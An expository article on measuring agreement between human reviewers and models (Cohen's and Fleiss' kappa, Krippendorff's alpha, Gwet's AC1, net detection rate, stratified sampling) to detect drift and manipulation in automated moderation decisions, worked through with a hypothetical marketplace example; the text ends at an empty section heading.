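# Using agreement between human reviewers and models to detect drift and manipulation in automated decisions

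## What agreement between reviewers and a model can show

Organisations use models to make large numbers of decisions, such as whether a post breaks a site's rules, what mark an essay earns, or whether a scan needs a second look. There are usually too many for people to check them all, so reviewers label a sample of the cases themselves, and an analyst compares their labels with the model's. The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two labellers give the same label. An analyst who tracks this rate from week to week can notice that the model, the cases or the reviewers have changed, or that someone is manipulating the system.

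Researchers measured agreement between human reviewers long before they compared reviewers with models. In content analysis, which sorts material such as newspaper articles or television programmes into categories, researchers have long had several coders sort the same material and reported how well they matched. Language models that score essays are usually tested on whether they agree with human markers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) traces this test to the older field of automated essay scoring, which was itself preceded by a century of research on how human markers differ. Crowdsourcing, in which many people label items for small payments, raised the problem of judging labellers without an answer key. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical solution, the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates the true labels and each labeller's error rates together.

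### From a case to a comparison

An imaginary marketplace receives 20,000 new listings from sellers each week. A model checks each one against the marketplace's rule on prohibited goods and either keeps or removes it. Software then draws 400 at random from the week's listings, both kept and removed, and people label them in blind review, without seeing the model's decisions. An analyst compares the two sets of labels.

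The model scores each listing. If the score reaches a set value, called the routing threshold, the listing goes to a human panel instead of receiving an automatic decision. The panel consists of two or more reviewers who decide by vote, discussion or adjudication.

In a normal week the 400 sampled listings come out like this:

| | Model removes | Model keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person removes | 32 | 8 | 40 |
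| Person keeps | 8 | 352 | 360 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The agreement rate is (32 + 352) / 400, or 96%. The sample is one fiftieth of the week's listings, so the 16 disagreements represent roughly 800 across the marketplace. A dashboard that only counted removals would show none of them, because the person and the model each remove 40 listings. Most of the agreement comes from easy listings that both sides keep. Of the 48 listings that at least one side removes, both remove 32, or two thirds. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by subtracting the agreement that the label frequencies would produce by chance.

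The reviewers removed 10% of the sample. That figure estimates prevalence, the share of listings that break the rule, only to the extent that the reviewers are right. Pinterest has estimated the prevalence of policy-violating content from daily samples for over a year, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses how far labelling errors could distort the estimates.

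*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a working pipeline at Meta. A language-model judge, which is a language model that scores or classifies the outputs of people or other models, rates customers' conversations with business chatbots. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands; otherwise, a more skilled reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning.

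### What to compare with what

An agreement rate of 96% between a person and a model means little unless you know how often two people agree. If two of the marketplace's reviewers agree on 95% of listings, the model is doing about as well as a colleague would. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar result from Liang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the points GPT-4 raised about scientific papers overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' points overlapped with each other.

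Netflix compares its LLM judge with human raters every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 short texts that tell viewers why a title might appeal to them. At least three people rate each text, and the majority answer becomes the reference label, which is treated as correct. The team then scores the judge and each rater against that label, and uses the spread among the raters as the standard for the judge. This probably raises the raters' scores slightly relative to the judge's, because only the raters' votes count towards the majority.

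Fresh cases may be harder one week than the next. An anchor set avoids this problem because it is a fixed set of cases with frozen human labels, which the current model re-scores at intervals. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that since neither the cases nor their labels can change, a lasting shift in the gap between the model's scores and the labels has to come from the model. Luo and Gao's team tests reviewers in a similar way, by adding cases with known answers to their ordinary queue without telling them.

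One can also compare a person's labels with their own earlier ones. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. On average, the workers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people should be more consistent in ordinary work. Even so, in some of the 16 disagreements in the marketplace's sample, the same reviewer would presumably have agreed with the model on another day.

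### Drift and manipulation

Drift is a change over time in the cases, the model, the reviewers or the rule. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the machine-learning literature, gives a formal definition that covers the cases and the rule. Write X for the features of a case and y for its correct label. Drift has occurred between times t and t+1 if

P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y).

Because P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X), the change can come from the mix of cases, from how cases map to correct labels, or from both. If the marketplace receives more knife listings in December, P(X) has changed. If it bans a type of knife it used to allow, P(y | X) has changed, and an identical listing now has a different correct label.

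The formula leaves out the labellers, and they drift too. A model drifts when it starts to give different answers to the same cases. This can happen without notice when a vendor updates the model but keeps its name, or when an engineer edits the prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* isolates the effect of changing the model version by keeping the papers and the prompt fixed.

Human ratings drift when individual reviewers change their standards or when the roster changes. Severity, a reviewer's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same cases, matters most. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human ratings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the stricter one joined partway through. From March to August 2026, the raw average score changed by only 0.002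 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who had scored what, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month. They cannot rule out that a change in the candidates explains part of the rise, but the raw average alone would have suggested that months of engineering had achieved nothing. Severity also varied with what was being judged. The reviewer who gave lower scores flagged critical failures less often, in 2.0% of recordings against the other's 5.0%.

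Changes to the rule are the easiest to document and perhaps the easiest to misread. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes having experts relabel an existing benchmark under the new policy, which shows exactly which labels change before anyone blames a labeller. At Netflix, the written guidelines serve as the raters' instructions and as the starting point for the model judge's rubric, so a revision reaches both the raters and the judge. Such a revision could change many decisions without changing the agreement rate, whereas one that reaches only the reviewers will lower it.

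The literature uses "judge drift" in two incompatible ways. Li uses it to mean that the judge itself has changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. It is safer to say specifically what changed.

Manipulation, unlike drift, is intentional. Manipulation of submissions means shaping a case so that the model gets it wrong, as when a seller respells the name of a banned product until the listing stays up. Tian and colleagues re-test their model on the newest content partly to catch such tactics. Manipulation by reviewers means labelling for some purpose other than applying the rule, as when a reviewer clears a friend's listings, clicks at random to collect the fee, or copies the model's answer after finding it out. Manipulation can lower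 agreement, as when a respelling fools the model but not the reviewer, or raise it, as when a reviewer copies the model.

### Why a fall in agreement has no single meaning

Suppose that the following week the person removes 20 listings that the model keeps, up from 8, and both sides keep 340, down from 352. Agreement drops to 372 out of 400, or 93%. Sellers may have begun to offer a prohibited product that is new to the model, or found a wording that gets banned goods past it. A stricter reviewer may have joined, or the marketplace may have widened its rule and told the reviewers without changing the model's instructions. Any of these can produce the same four numbers. Agreement can also fall to 93% if a vendor update makes the model more lenient and it keeps 12 of the 32 listings that both sides used to remove. Some movement from week to week is chance.

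Depending on the cause, a team would retrain the model, talk to a reviewer or investigate sellers. Li notes that a team that guesses the cause wrong may roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real regression as a quirk of the judge. Telling the causes apart takes further comparisons, especially with frozen labels.

Agreement between reviewers can fall even as the quality of their labels improves. Luo and Gao observe that this may happen when raters who had been marking nearly everything negative begin to find the positives. For example, two marketplace reviewers who approve every listing agree 100% of the time. If one of them starts reviewing properly and removes 40 of 400 listings, their agreement falls to 90%.

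### Agreement and correctness

With two possible labels, one labeller must be wrong wherever the two disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the comparison cannot show which. Counting errors over the sample gives

model's errors + reviewers' errors = disagreements + 2 × shared errors.

The marketplace can observe the 16 disagreements but not the errors that both sides share. If 20 of the 352 listings that both sides kept are counterfeit handbags with convincing photographs, agreement is still 96%, but the two sides have made 56 errors between them and about 1,000 counterfeits a week go on sale. A workflow that escalates only disagreements will never send any of these counterfeits to a second reviewer.

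Reviewers and a model can share errors for ordinary reasons. In the traditional moderation pipeline that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes, experts label content according to written guidelines and engineers train the model on those labels, so a gap in the guidelines can affect both the reviewers and the model. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a cautionary case from content analysis. UCLA researchers classifying television violence worked hard to get their coders to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll add that some tasks, such as identifying sexist language, have no single correct label, so disagreement between careful reviewers on those tasks is information worth keeping.

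Tian and colleagues therefore measure both reliability, which is how consistently labellers match one another, and correctness, which is how well they match labels from subject experts. High reliability with low correctness suggests that the labellers have all misunderstood the policy in the same way, which calls for broad retraining. Low reliability suggests an ambiguous policy or poor training.

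Replacing the human reviewer with a second model makes shared errors harder to avoid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On data from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models, every pair did so more often than the 12.7% expected from random choice. The correlation was stronger among more accurate models, so using a more accurate second model does not obviously help.

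Asking more reviewers doesn't help if they share the same bias. Suppose an independent reviewer confirms a correct label 90% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time. Each confirmation triples the odds that the label is right, so three multiply the odds by 27. Now suppose something about the case leads reviewers to confirm the incorrect label 90% of the time as well. Reviewers are then equally likely to confirm a correct or an incorrect label, so even thirty confirmations leave the odds unchanged. Yang and colleagues prove that a procedure that treats such confirmations as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that asking for a fresh label instead of a verdict on the existing one helps under some conditions.

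It is hard to say how common shared errors are, because few people look for them. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 cases in which its two best models had differed from the human annotators. In a significant portion only the annotators were wrong, and in a few both sides were. The study did not examine the cases where the models and annotators agreed, but speculated that errors there would be very rare because those cases are likely to be easier. That may hold for short arguments about the minimum wage, but it seems unlikely to hold where sellers are trying to deceive.

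Luo and Gao give the clearest example of what an independent check can find. Their judge panel had been in production for over a year, and its component metrics looked acceptable. They then measured it against audited labels using the net detection rate (Youden's J), which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect labeller scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The panel scored −0.022 on conversations in which the chatbot could have answered and did not. The people working alongside it had been compensating for its errors. Later in the project, the human reviewers' labels no longer differed from the auditors' on any dimension. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable and advise against reporting any figure for it.

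## Choosing and computing the agreement statistic

The marketplace's analyst can compute several agreement statistics from the same 400 pairs of labels. When the mix of listings changes, some rise while others fall, so the choice of statistic affects which weeks look bad.

### The agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate, written p_o in the formulas below, is 0.96 in the marketplace's normal week. It is easy to understand, it works with any set of labels, and most of the other statistics are calculated from it. But it is high whenever one label dominates. For example, a model that kept every listing would agree with the reviewers 90% of the time.

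The psychologist Jacob Cohen published his correction for chance agreement in 1960. The formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_e is the agreement to expect if each labeller used the labels as often as they really do, but without looking at the cases. The person and the model each remove 10% of listings. Two labellers who removed 10% at random would both remove 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. So p_e = 0.82, and

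κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The model that keeps everything scores 0, because its expected agreement with the reviewers is also 90%.

Kappa is noisier than the agreement rate. A common approximation to its standard error is

SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e),

which gives 0.0098 / 0.18, or about 0.05. A 95% interval for the marketplace's kappa therefore runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.88, while the interval for the agreement rate runs from 94% to 98%. With 400 cases a week, a good deal of the movement in kappa will be chance.

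However, kappa can distinguish between weeks that have the same agreement rate. The marketplace's agreement could fall to 93% in either of the two ways described earlier. Kappa is 0.66 if the person removes 12 listings that both sides used to keep, but 0.55 if the model keeps 12 of the 32 listings that both sides used to remove. Because removals are rare, losing 12 shared removals lowers kappa more than losing 12 shared keeps.

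Cohen's kappa suits two labellers who have both labelled every case with unordered labels, such as one person and one model labelling the weekly sample. If several people share the human labelling, kappa combines their labels as if they came from one labeller, which hides any differences among them.

### How far kappa falls below raw agreement in practice

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges. One of their three benchmarks was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one or call a tie. Over 2,391 comparisons, the judges' exact agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below exact agreement. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, or another chance-corrected statistic, as the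 headline figure.

Chance correction probably explains only about half of that gap. The difference between the agreement rate and kappa is always p_e(1 − κ), where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues put p_e on MT-Bench at about one third, which is what three equally common labels would give. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Ties probably explain the rest, because their exact-agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them.

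*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers another check. It reports that on 120 MT-Bench items, the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49. Those figures imply chance agreement of almost exactly one third. On the same assumption, the best of the 21 judges, with a kappa of 0.51, would agree with the experts about 67% of the time if ties were counted, instead of 85%. A monitoring team could make the same mistake by computing its agreement rate on clear cases and its kappa on all cases.

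The study is more convincing on how much kappa depends on the cases being judged. The 21 judges' kappas spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench and 60.4 points on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A vendor's published kappa is therefore weak evidence of how its model will perform on marketplace listings.

### Ordered scores

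Suppose that people and a model mark essays from 1 to 6. Ordinary kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 1 against a 6. Cohen published a weighted version in 1968 to deal with this, and researchers on automated essay scoring usually report the form with quadratic weights:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (K − 1)².

Here K is the number of possible scores, O_ij is the share of essays that get score i from one labeller and j from the other, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Unlike a correlation, the statistic falls when one labeller scores every essay one point lower than the other.

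Quadratic weighted kappa (κ_w) can be high even when exact agreement is poor. Suppose two markers' scores have the same mean and standard deviation, but differ by one point on half of the essays. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, κ_w is 0.83. If it falls to 0.8 in the next batch, the same disagreements give a κ_w of 0.61. A fall in κ_w may therefore only mean that the essays have become more similar, so it helps to report exact agreement and the standard deviations alongside κ_w.

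### More than two labellers

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended chance-corrected agreement to cases with several labels each. Let n be the number of labels per case and n_ij the number of labellers who gave case i the label j. The share of pairs of labellers who agree on case i is

P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Fleiss' kappa is (P̄ − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P̄ is the average of P_i over all cases. P_e is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the whole pool.

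Suppose three reviewers at the marketplace each label all 400 listings. All three keep 342 listings and all three remove 28, while two of the three remove 12 and only one removes the other 18. The agreement on each listing, P_i, is 1 for the 370 unanimous listings and 1/3 for the 30 split ones, so the average, P̄, is 0.95. Removals make up 126 of the 1,200 labels, or 10.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.81 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.73. Given the noise, the model's kappa of 0.78 with the person is about as good as the reviewers' agreement with each other.

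Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every case, though different people can label different cases. Because it pools all the labels, one careless reviewer among several good ones can go unnoticed. Computing Cohen's kappa for each pair of reviewers would make it possible to identify that person.

Real review queues rarely produce the same number of labels for every case. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, copes with this by working from disagreement:

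α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same case, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool regardless of case. Written out,

D_o = (1/N) Σ_u [1 / (m_u − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} d(i, j) and D_e = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} d(i, j).

Here m_u is the number of labels on case u, and N is the total number of labels. The inner sum in D_o runs over pairs of labels on one case, and the sum in D_e runs over all pairs in the pool. The calculation excludes cases with only one label. The analyst chooses d to suit the type of label. For unordered labels, d is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, d is the squared difference.

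In the marketplace's weekly sample, D_o is 0.04 and D_e is 0.18, so alpha is 0.78, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Alpha and kappa differ more when the labellers use the labels at different rates, because alpha pools their label frequencies. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.289 and an alpha of 0.257 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha in its statistical test of model judges and notes that alpha supports many labellers, missing labels, and both ordered and unordered labels. Alpha is probably the best single choice for a rotating pool of reviewers, but it assumes in effect that labels are missing for harmless reasons. If reviewers can skip difficult listings, alpha will be too high.

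Alpha can also be high when there is a large systematic error. Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B repeatedly on the same MT-Bench comparisons and got an alpha of 0.992 between runs. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the model changed its verdict on 18.9% of the comparisons because of a consistent bias toward one position.

### When violations become rare

In the earlier example with one person and one model, we assume for now that the person is always right. The model catches 80% of violations (32 of 40) and wrongly removes 2.2% of acceptable listings (8 of 360). A ban elsewhere then leads sellers of prohibited goods to leave, and the prevalence of violations falls from 10% to 2%. The model has not changed, and its error rates stay the same.

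Of 20,000 listings a week, 400 now break the rule. The model removes 320 of these and about 436 of the 19,600 acceptable ones. The agreement rate rises from 96% to 97.4%. Chance agreement rises more, from 82% to 94%, because two labellers that keep nearly everything will nearly always match by chance. Kappa therefore falls from 0.78 to 0.54.

Most of this comes from kappa's denominator, 1 − p_e, which is 0.18 at 10% prevalence and 0.056 at 2%. Each percentage point of disagreement therefore lowers kappa by about 5.6 points at 10% prevalence and by almost 18 points at 2%. An analyst who watched only kappa would conclude that the model had become much worse.

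Kappa is valid here in one sense, because it reflects how well the reviewers and the model agree about this week's removals. Of the roughly 756 listings the model now removes each week, only 42% deserve it, down from 80%, so a seller whose listing is removed has more reason to complain. To detect drift, though, the analyst needs to know whether the model has changed, and kappa doesn't separate that from a change in the listings.

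In the extreme case, where one side gives every item the same label, kappa carries no information. RewardBench, the third of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks, pairs a better answer with a worse one. Its standard loading procedure always puts the better answer first, so the correct label never varies and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The marketplace's kappa would also be 0 in a week when its reviewers found nothing to remove and the model removed a few listings.

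Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, had a milder version of this problem. They inserted faults into records of simulated household tasks and had three raters check the label attached to each fault. The raters confirmed the label in 98.1% of 470 verdicts, were uncertain in the rest and never called a label wrong. On records that several raters saw, they agreed 90% to 100% of the time, but in one session Fleiss' kappa was only 0.45. Zuniga and colleagues therefore treat raw agreement as their main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound.

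Discounting the low kappa seems reasonable, but the high raw agreement isn't strong evidence either. The raters may have had almost no wrong labels to catch, so we can't tell from either number whether they would have caught one. Planting some wrong labels would have tested this better.

### Whether Gwet's AC1 solves the problem

Kilem Gwet, a statistician, proposed AC1 in 2008 as a statistic that stays high when labellers agree on nearly everything. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With q possible labels, and π_k as the average share of label k across the labellers,

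p_e = Σ_k π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1).

With two labels, p_e is 2π(1 − π). Gwet reasons that labellers guess only on hard cases, so most of their agreement on easy cases is genuine. Gwet estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π) and assumes that half of them match. For the marketplace, π is 0.1 and p_e is 0.18, so AC1 = (0.96 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.95. AC1 extends to several labellers and to missing labels, and a weighted version, AC2, handles ordered scores.

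Gwet's reasoning has some merit. Kappa's chance model assumes that reviewers decide on 400 listings at random, at their usual removal rate, but real reviewers don't do this. It also seems odd to call two people unreliable when they disagree on one case in fifty. But Gwet estimates how often people guess from the label frequencies alone, without measuring how hard the cases are.

Vach and Gerke argued in 2023 that AC1 is not a substitute for kappa. At a given agreement rate, AC1 rises as one label becomes rarer, whereas kappa falls. AC1 can also be nonzero when the two labellers' decisions are unrelated.

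In the marketplace example, at 2% prevalence, the working model has an AC1 of 0.973. If an engineer accidentally disables the model so that it keeps every listing, it agrees with the person on 98% of listings. AC1 rises to 0.980, while kappa falls to 0. An analyst who tracked only AC1 would record an improvement even though the marketplace had stopped removing prohibited goods. AC1 is a defensible measure of how seldom reviewers contradict one another, but it's poor at detecting failure in a model that looks for something rare.

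### Net detection rate

The net detection rate, J = TPR − FPR, avoids the problem because the true-positive rate (TPR) is measured only on violations and the false-positive rate (FPR) only on acceptable listings. A change in the number of violations therefore does not change J as long as the model's error rates stay the same. For the marketplace, J = 32/40 − 8/360 = 0.78, which matches kappa because the person and the model remove the same number of listings that week.

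The statistic also has a direct meaning for anyone who uses a model to estimate how common something is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive it from the share of cases that a labeller flags. If true prevalence is p, the labeller flags

y = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + J × p.

The flagged share therefore changes by J times the change in true prevalence. When the marketplace's prevalence falls by 8 percentage points, the model's removal rate falls by 0.78 × 8, or 6.2 points, from 10% to 3.8%. If J were 0, the removal rate would not change.

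An analyst who knows both error rates can recover prevalence as (y − FPR) / J. Luo and Gao point out that the variance of this corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so if J is halved, the team needs about four times as many cases for the same precision.

Here are all four statistics for the marketplace's model at different prevalences, with its error rates held fixed:

| Prevalence | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | Net detection rate |
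|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations and the share of non-violations labelled correctly, because people find it familiar. It equals (J + 1) / 2, where J is the net detection rate, so it ranks labellers in the same order as J. In one of their examples, two judges label 1,000 items, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 other items. Judge B finds 47 and wrongly flags 69. B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%) and kappa (0.42 to 0.38), but A has the higher net detection rate (0.61 to 0.49).

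Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is right for their purpose of comparing the prevalence of violations between models. A marketplace that removes listings automatically may prefer the other judge, because A finds 16 more violations but also makes 64 more mistaken removals. J gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a percentage point of FPR, even when acceptable cases outnumber violations eleven to one. It is better for measuring whether a labeller has changed than for judging whether the benefits of its decisions outweigh the harms.

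Their simulation gives some support for using J to compare models. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common score that ignores correctly kept items. The simulation did not include kappa. It also drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many simulated judges were much worse than any a company would deploy.

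J can still change when the model hasn't. If sellers of obvious contraband leave and only the careful ones remain, the model will catch a smaller share of violations. Luo and Gao say that a team should re-estimate the rate after any change to the product, traffic, guidelines, reference process, prompt or underlying model. J is also noisy when violations are rare. A random sample of 400 at 2% prevalence contains about eight violations, and the standard error of J is about 0.14, compared with 0.06 at 10% prevalence.

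Above all, J requires a reference label that the team can trust, because errors in that label make J depend on prevalence again. Suppose the marketplace uses a single reviewer as its reference, and this reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes 2% of acceptable listings. At 10% prevalence, a perfect model would score a J of only 0.82 against this reviewer. At 2% prevalence, it would score 0.48, because more than half of the listings that the reviewer removes would be acceptable.

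If three such reviewers make their mistakes independently, using their majority vote would raise the perfect model's score at 2% to 0.94. A team without a reference of that quality is measuring agreement rather than accuracy, whatever formula it uses. In that case, kappa or alpha would at least have the advantage of being labelled as a measure of agreement.

### Conventional cut-offs

People often interpret kappa with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Krippendorff is stricter about alpha, and advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

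These conventions have some use for describing a finished set of labels, but they make bad alarm levels. Landis and Koch themselves described their divisions as arbitrary. In the marketplace, when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, kappa drops from "substantial" to "moderate" even though the model hasn't changed. In the week when agreement falls to 93% because the person removes 12 more listings, kappa drops from 0.78 to 0.66, but both values are "substantial". An alarm fixed at 0.60 would therefore go off for the harmless change in prevalence but not for the fall in agreement, which needs investigating.

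Sampling error makes the cut-offs even less reliable. The interval of 0.67 to 0.88 around the marketplace's normal kappa covers all of Krippendorff's tentative range and reaches into "almost perfect". A pipeline that normally runs at 0.78 would repeatedly cross a 0.80 cut-off in both directions by chance from week to week. The cut-offs also don't transfer between statistics. Agreement on the same 400 listings is "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

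It makes more sense to compare an agreement statistic with its past values on similar cases and with what human reviewers achieve on the same cases.

### Testing the model against a left-out reviewer

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test compares a model with human reviewers to formally test whether the model can replace one of them. It needs at least three reviewers and usually 50 to 100 cases that several of them have labelled, but no reference label.

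The test leaves out one reviewer at a time. For each case, the analyst works out what share of the remaining reviewers gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the left-out reviewer. Whichever has the higher share wins the case, and a tie counts as a win for both. Let ρ_f be the share of cases that the model wins and ρ_h the share that the left-out reviewer wins. A paired t-test then checks whether

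ρ_f > ρ_h − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The analyst repeats this for every reviewer and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it clears the bar against at least half of the reviewers.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. With basic prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of ratings of text summaries, while most passed on four other datasets. Results also varied between questions within a dataset. When describing skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. This variation is a reason to run the test separately for each question that reviewers answer.

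The test's result depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the reviewers are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They reason that experts cost more, so a company gains more by replacing them, but this makes the test most lenient where the human labels are best. In their analysis, nearly every model passed once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A model may also fail only because the reviewers disagree a lot or the sample is too small.

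Rare labels cause trouble here as well. In the exercise in which three reviewers each labelled 400 listings, a model that keeps every listing would pass against all three. A left-out reviewer beats this model on the 28 listings that everyone removes. If the listings that only one reviewer removes are split equally among the three, the model beats each reviewer on 6 listings. All the other listings are ties. The reviewer's advantage is therefore 22 / 400, or 5.5 percentage points, which with 400 cases is significantly less than an allowance of 10.

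Calderon and colleagues saw something similar on SummEval. Human raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and the only model that did well on that question also gave the top score almost every time. They describe a version of the test that weights cases to offset this imbalance, and a marketplace with few violations should use it.

Omar and colleagues offer a different test that avoids this failure. They repeatedly resample the cases, draw at least three human labels for each, replace one of them with the model's label, and compute Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, allowing for sampling error, the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. In the marketplace exercise, swapping in the model that keeps everything would cut alpha from 0.73 to about 0.33, but the test allows a fall of only about 0.03.

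The newer test also doesn't require a record of who gave which label, so it suits a large pool of reviewers who each label a few cases. The older test needs roughly 30 or more cases from each person for its t-test. Models given a standard prompt to reason step by step passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 cases were often enough, and advise against using the test when the human reviewers' own alpha is below 0.2.

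A pass applies only to the model version and the kinds of cases in the sample, so the marketplace would have to repeat either test after a model update. Both tests use the reviewers' collective labels as the standard, so a model that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers is more likely to pass.

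## Drawing the cases that people review

The calculations so far assume that the 400 labelled listings are representative of the week's 20,000. That holds only if every listing had the same chance of selection, or if the analyst knows the chances and corrects for them. The results also depend on who labels the listings and what they can see while labelling.

### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, each of the marketplace's listings has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, and the sample's agreement rate needs no adjustment. Reviewers should see each listing as it stood when the model scored it. If the seller has edited it since, the reviewer and the model may disagree only because they assessed different versions.

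The drawback is that reviewers spend most of their time on easy cases. A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and takes a set number from each, so the team can review more of the doubtful ones. Suppose the model has low confidence in 10% of listings, and reviewers disagree with it on 22% of those but on only 2% of the rest. The true disagreement rate is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4%. If the analyst draws 200 listings from each group, reviewers will disagree with the model on about 44 of the low-confidence listings and 4 of the others. The raw rate is then 48 / 400, or 12%, which is three times the true rate.

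Weighting fixes this. Each sampled low-confidence listing represents 2,000 / 200 = 10 listings, and each of the others represents 18,000 / 200 = 90. The estimate is therefore

(44 × 10 + 4 × 90) / 20,000 = 4%.

Kappa and the net detection rate also need to be weighted. The analyst fills in the two-by-two table with sums of weights instead of counts of listings, then uses the ordinary formulas.

Raw rates also create false trends. If the team draws 100 low-confidence listings and 300 others one week, the raw disagreement rate is 7%. If it draws 200 of each the next week, the rate rises to 12%, although neither the model nor the reviewers have changed.

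Over-sampling low-confidence listings improves the estimate for that group much more than it improves the overall estimate. The standard error of the overall disagreement rate is 0.98 percentage points with a simple random sample of 400 and 0.94 with the even split. The best split, about 100 low-confidence listings and 300 others, lowers it to 0.84. Within the low-confidence group, the standard error falls from 6.5 points with 40 listings to 2.9 with 200.

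Weighting can't correct for a group that the team never sampled. A team that reviews only low-confidence cases won't see the model's confident mistakes. The human panel's cases have the same problem, because the software selects them by score.

Disagreement between models can also help find doubtful cases, as a model's confidence can. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers labelled the 10 texts that language models had agreed on most and the 10 they had agreed on least. The crowdworkers disagreed more on the texts that had divided the models. Their Gini impurity, which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those on a text will differ, was 14 percentage points higher on those texts. Twenty texts is a small sample, but disagreement between models looks like a reasonable basis for a stratum.

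### Appeals and user reports

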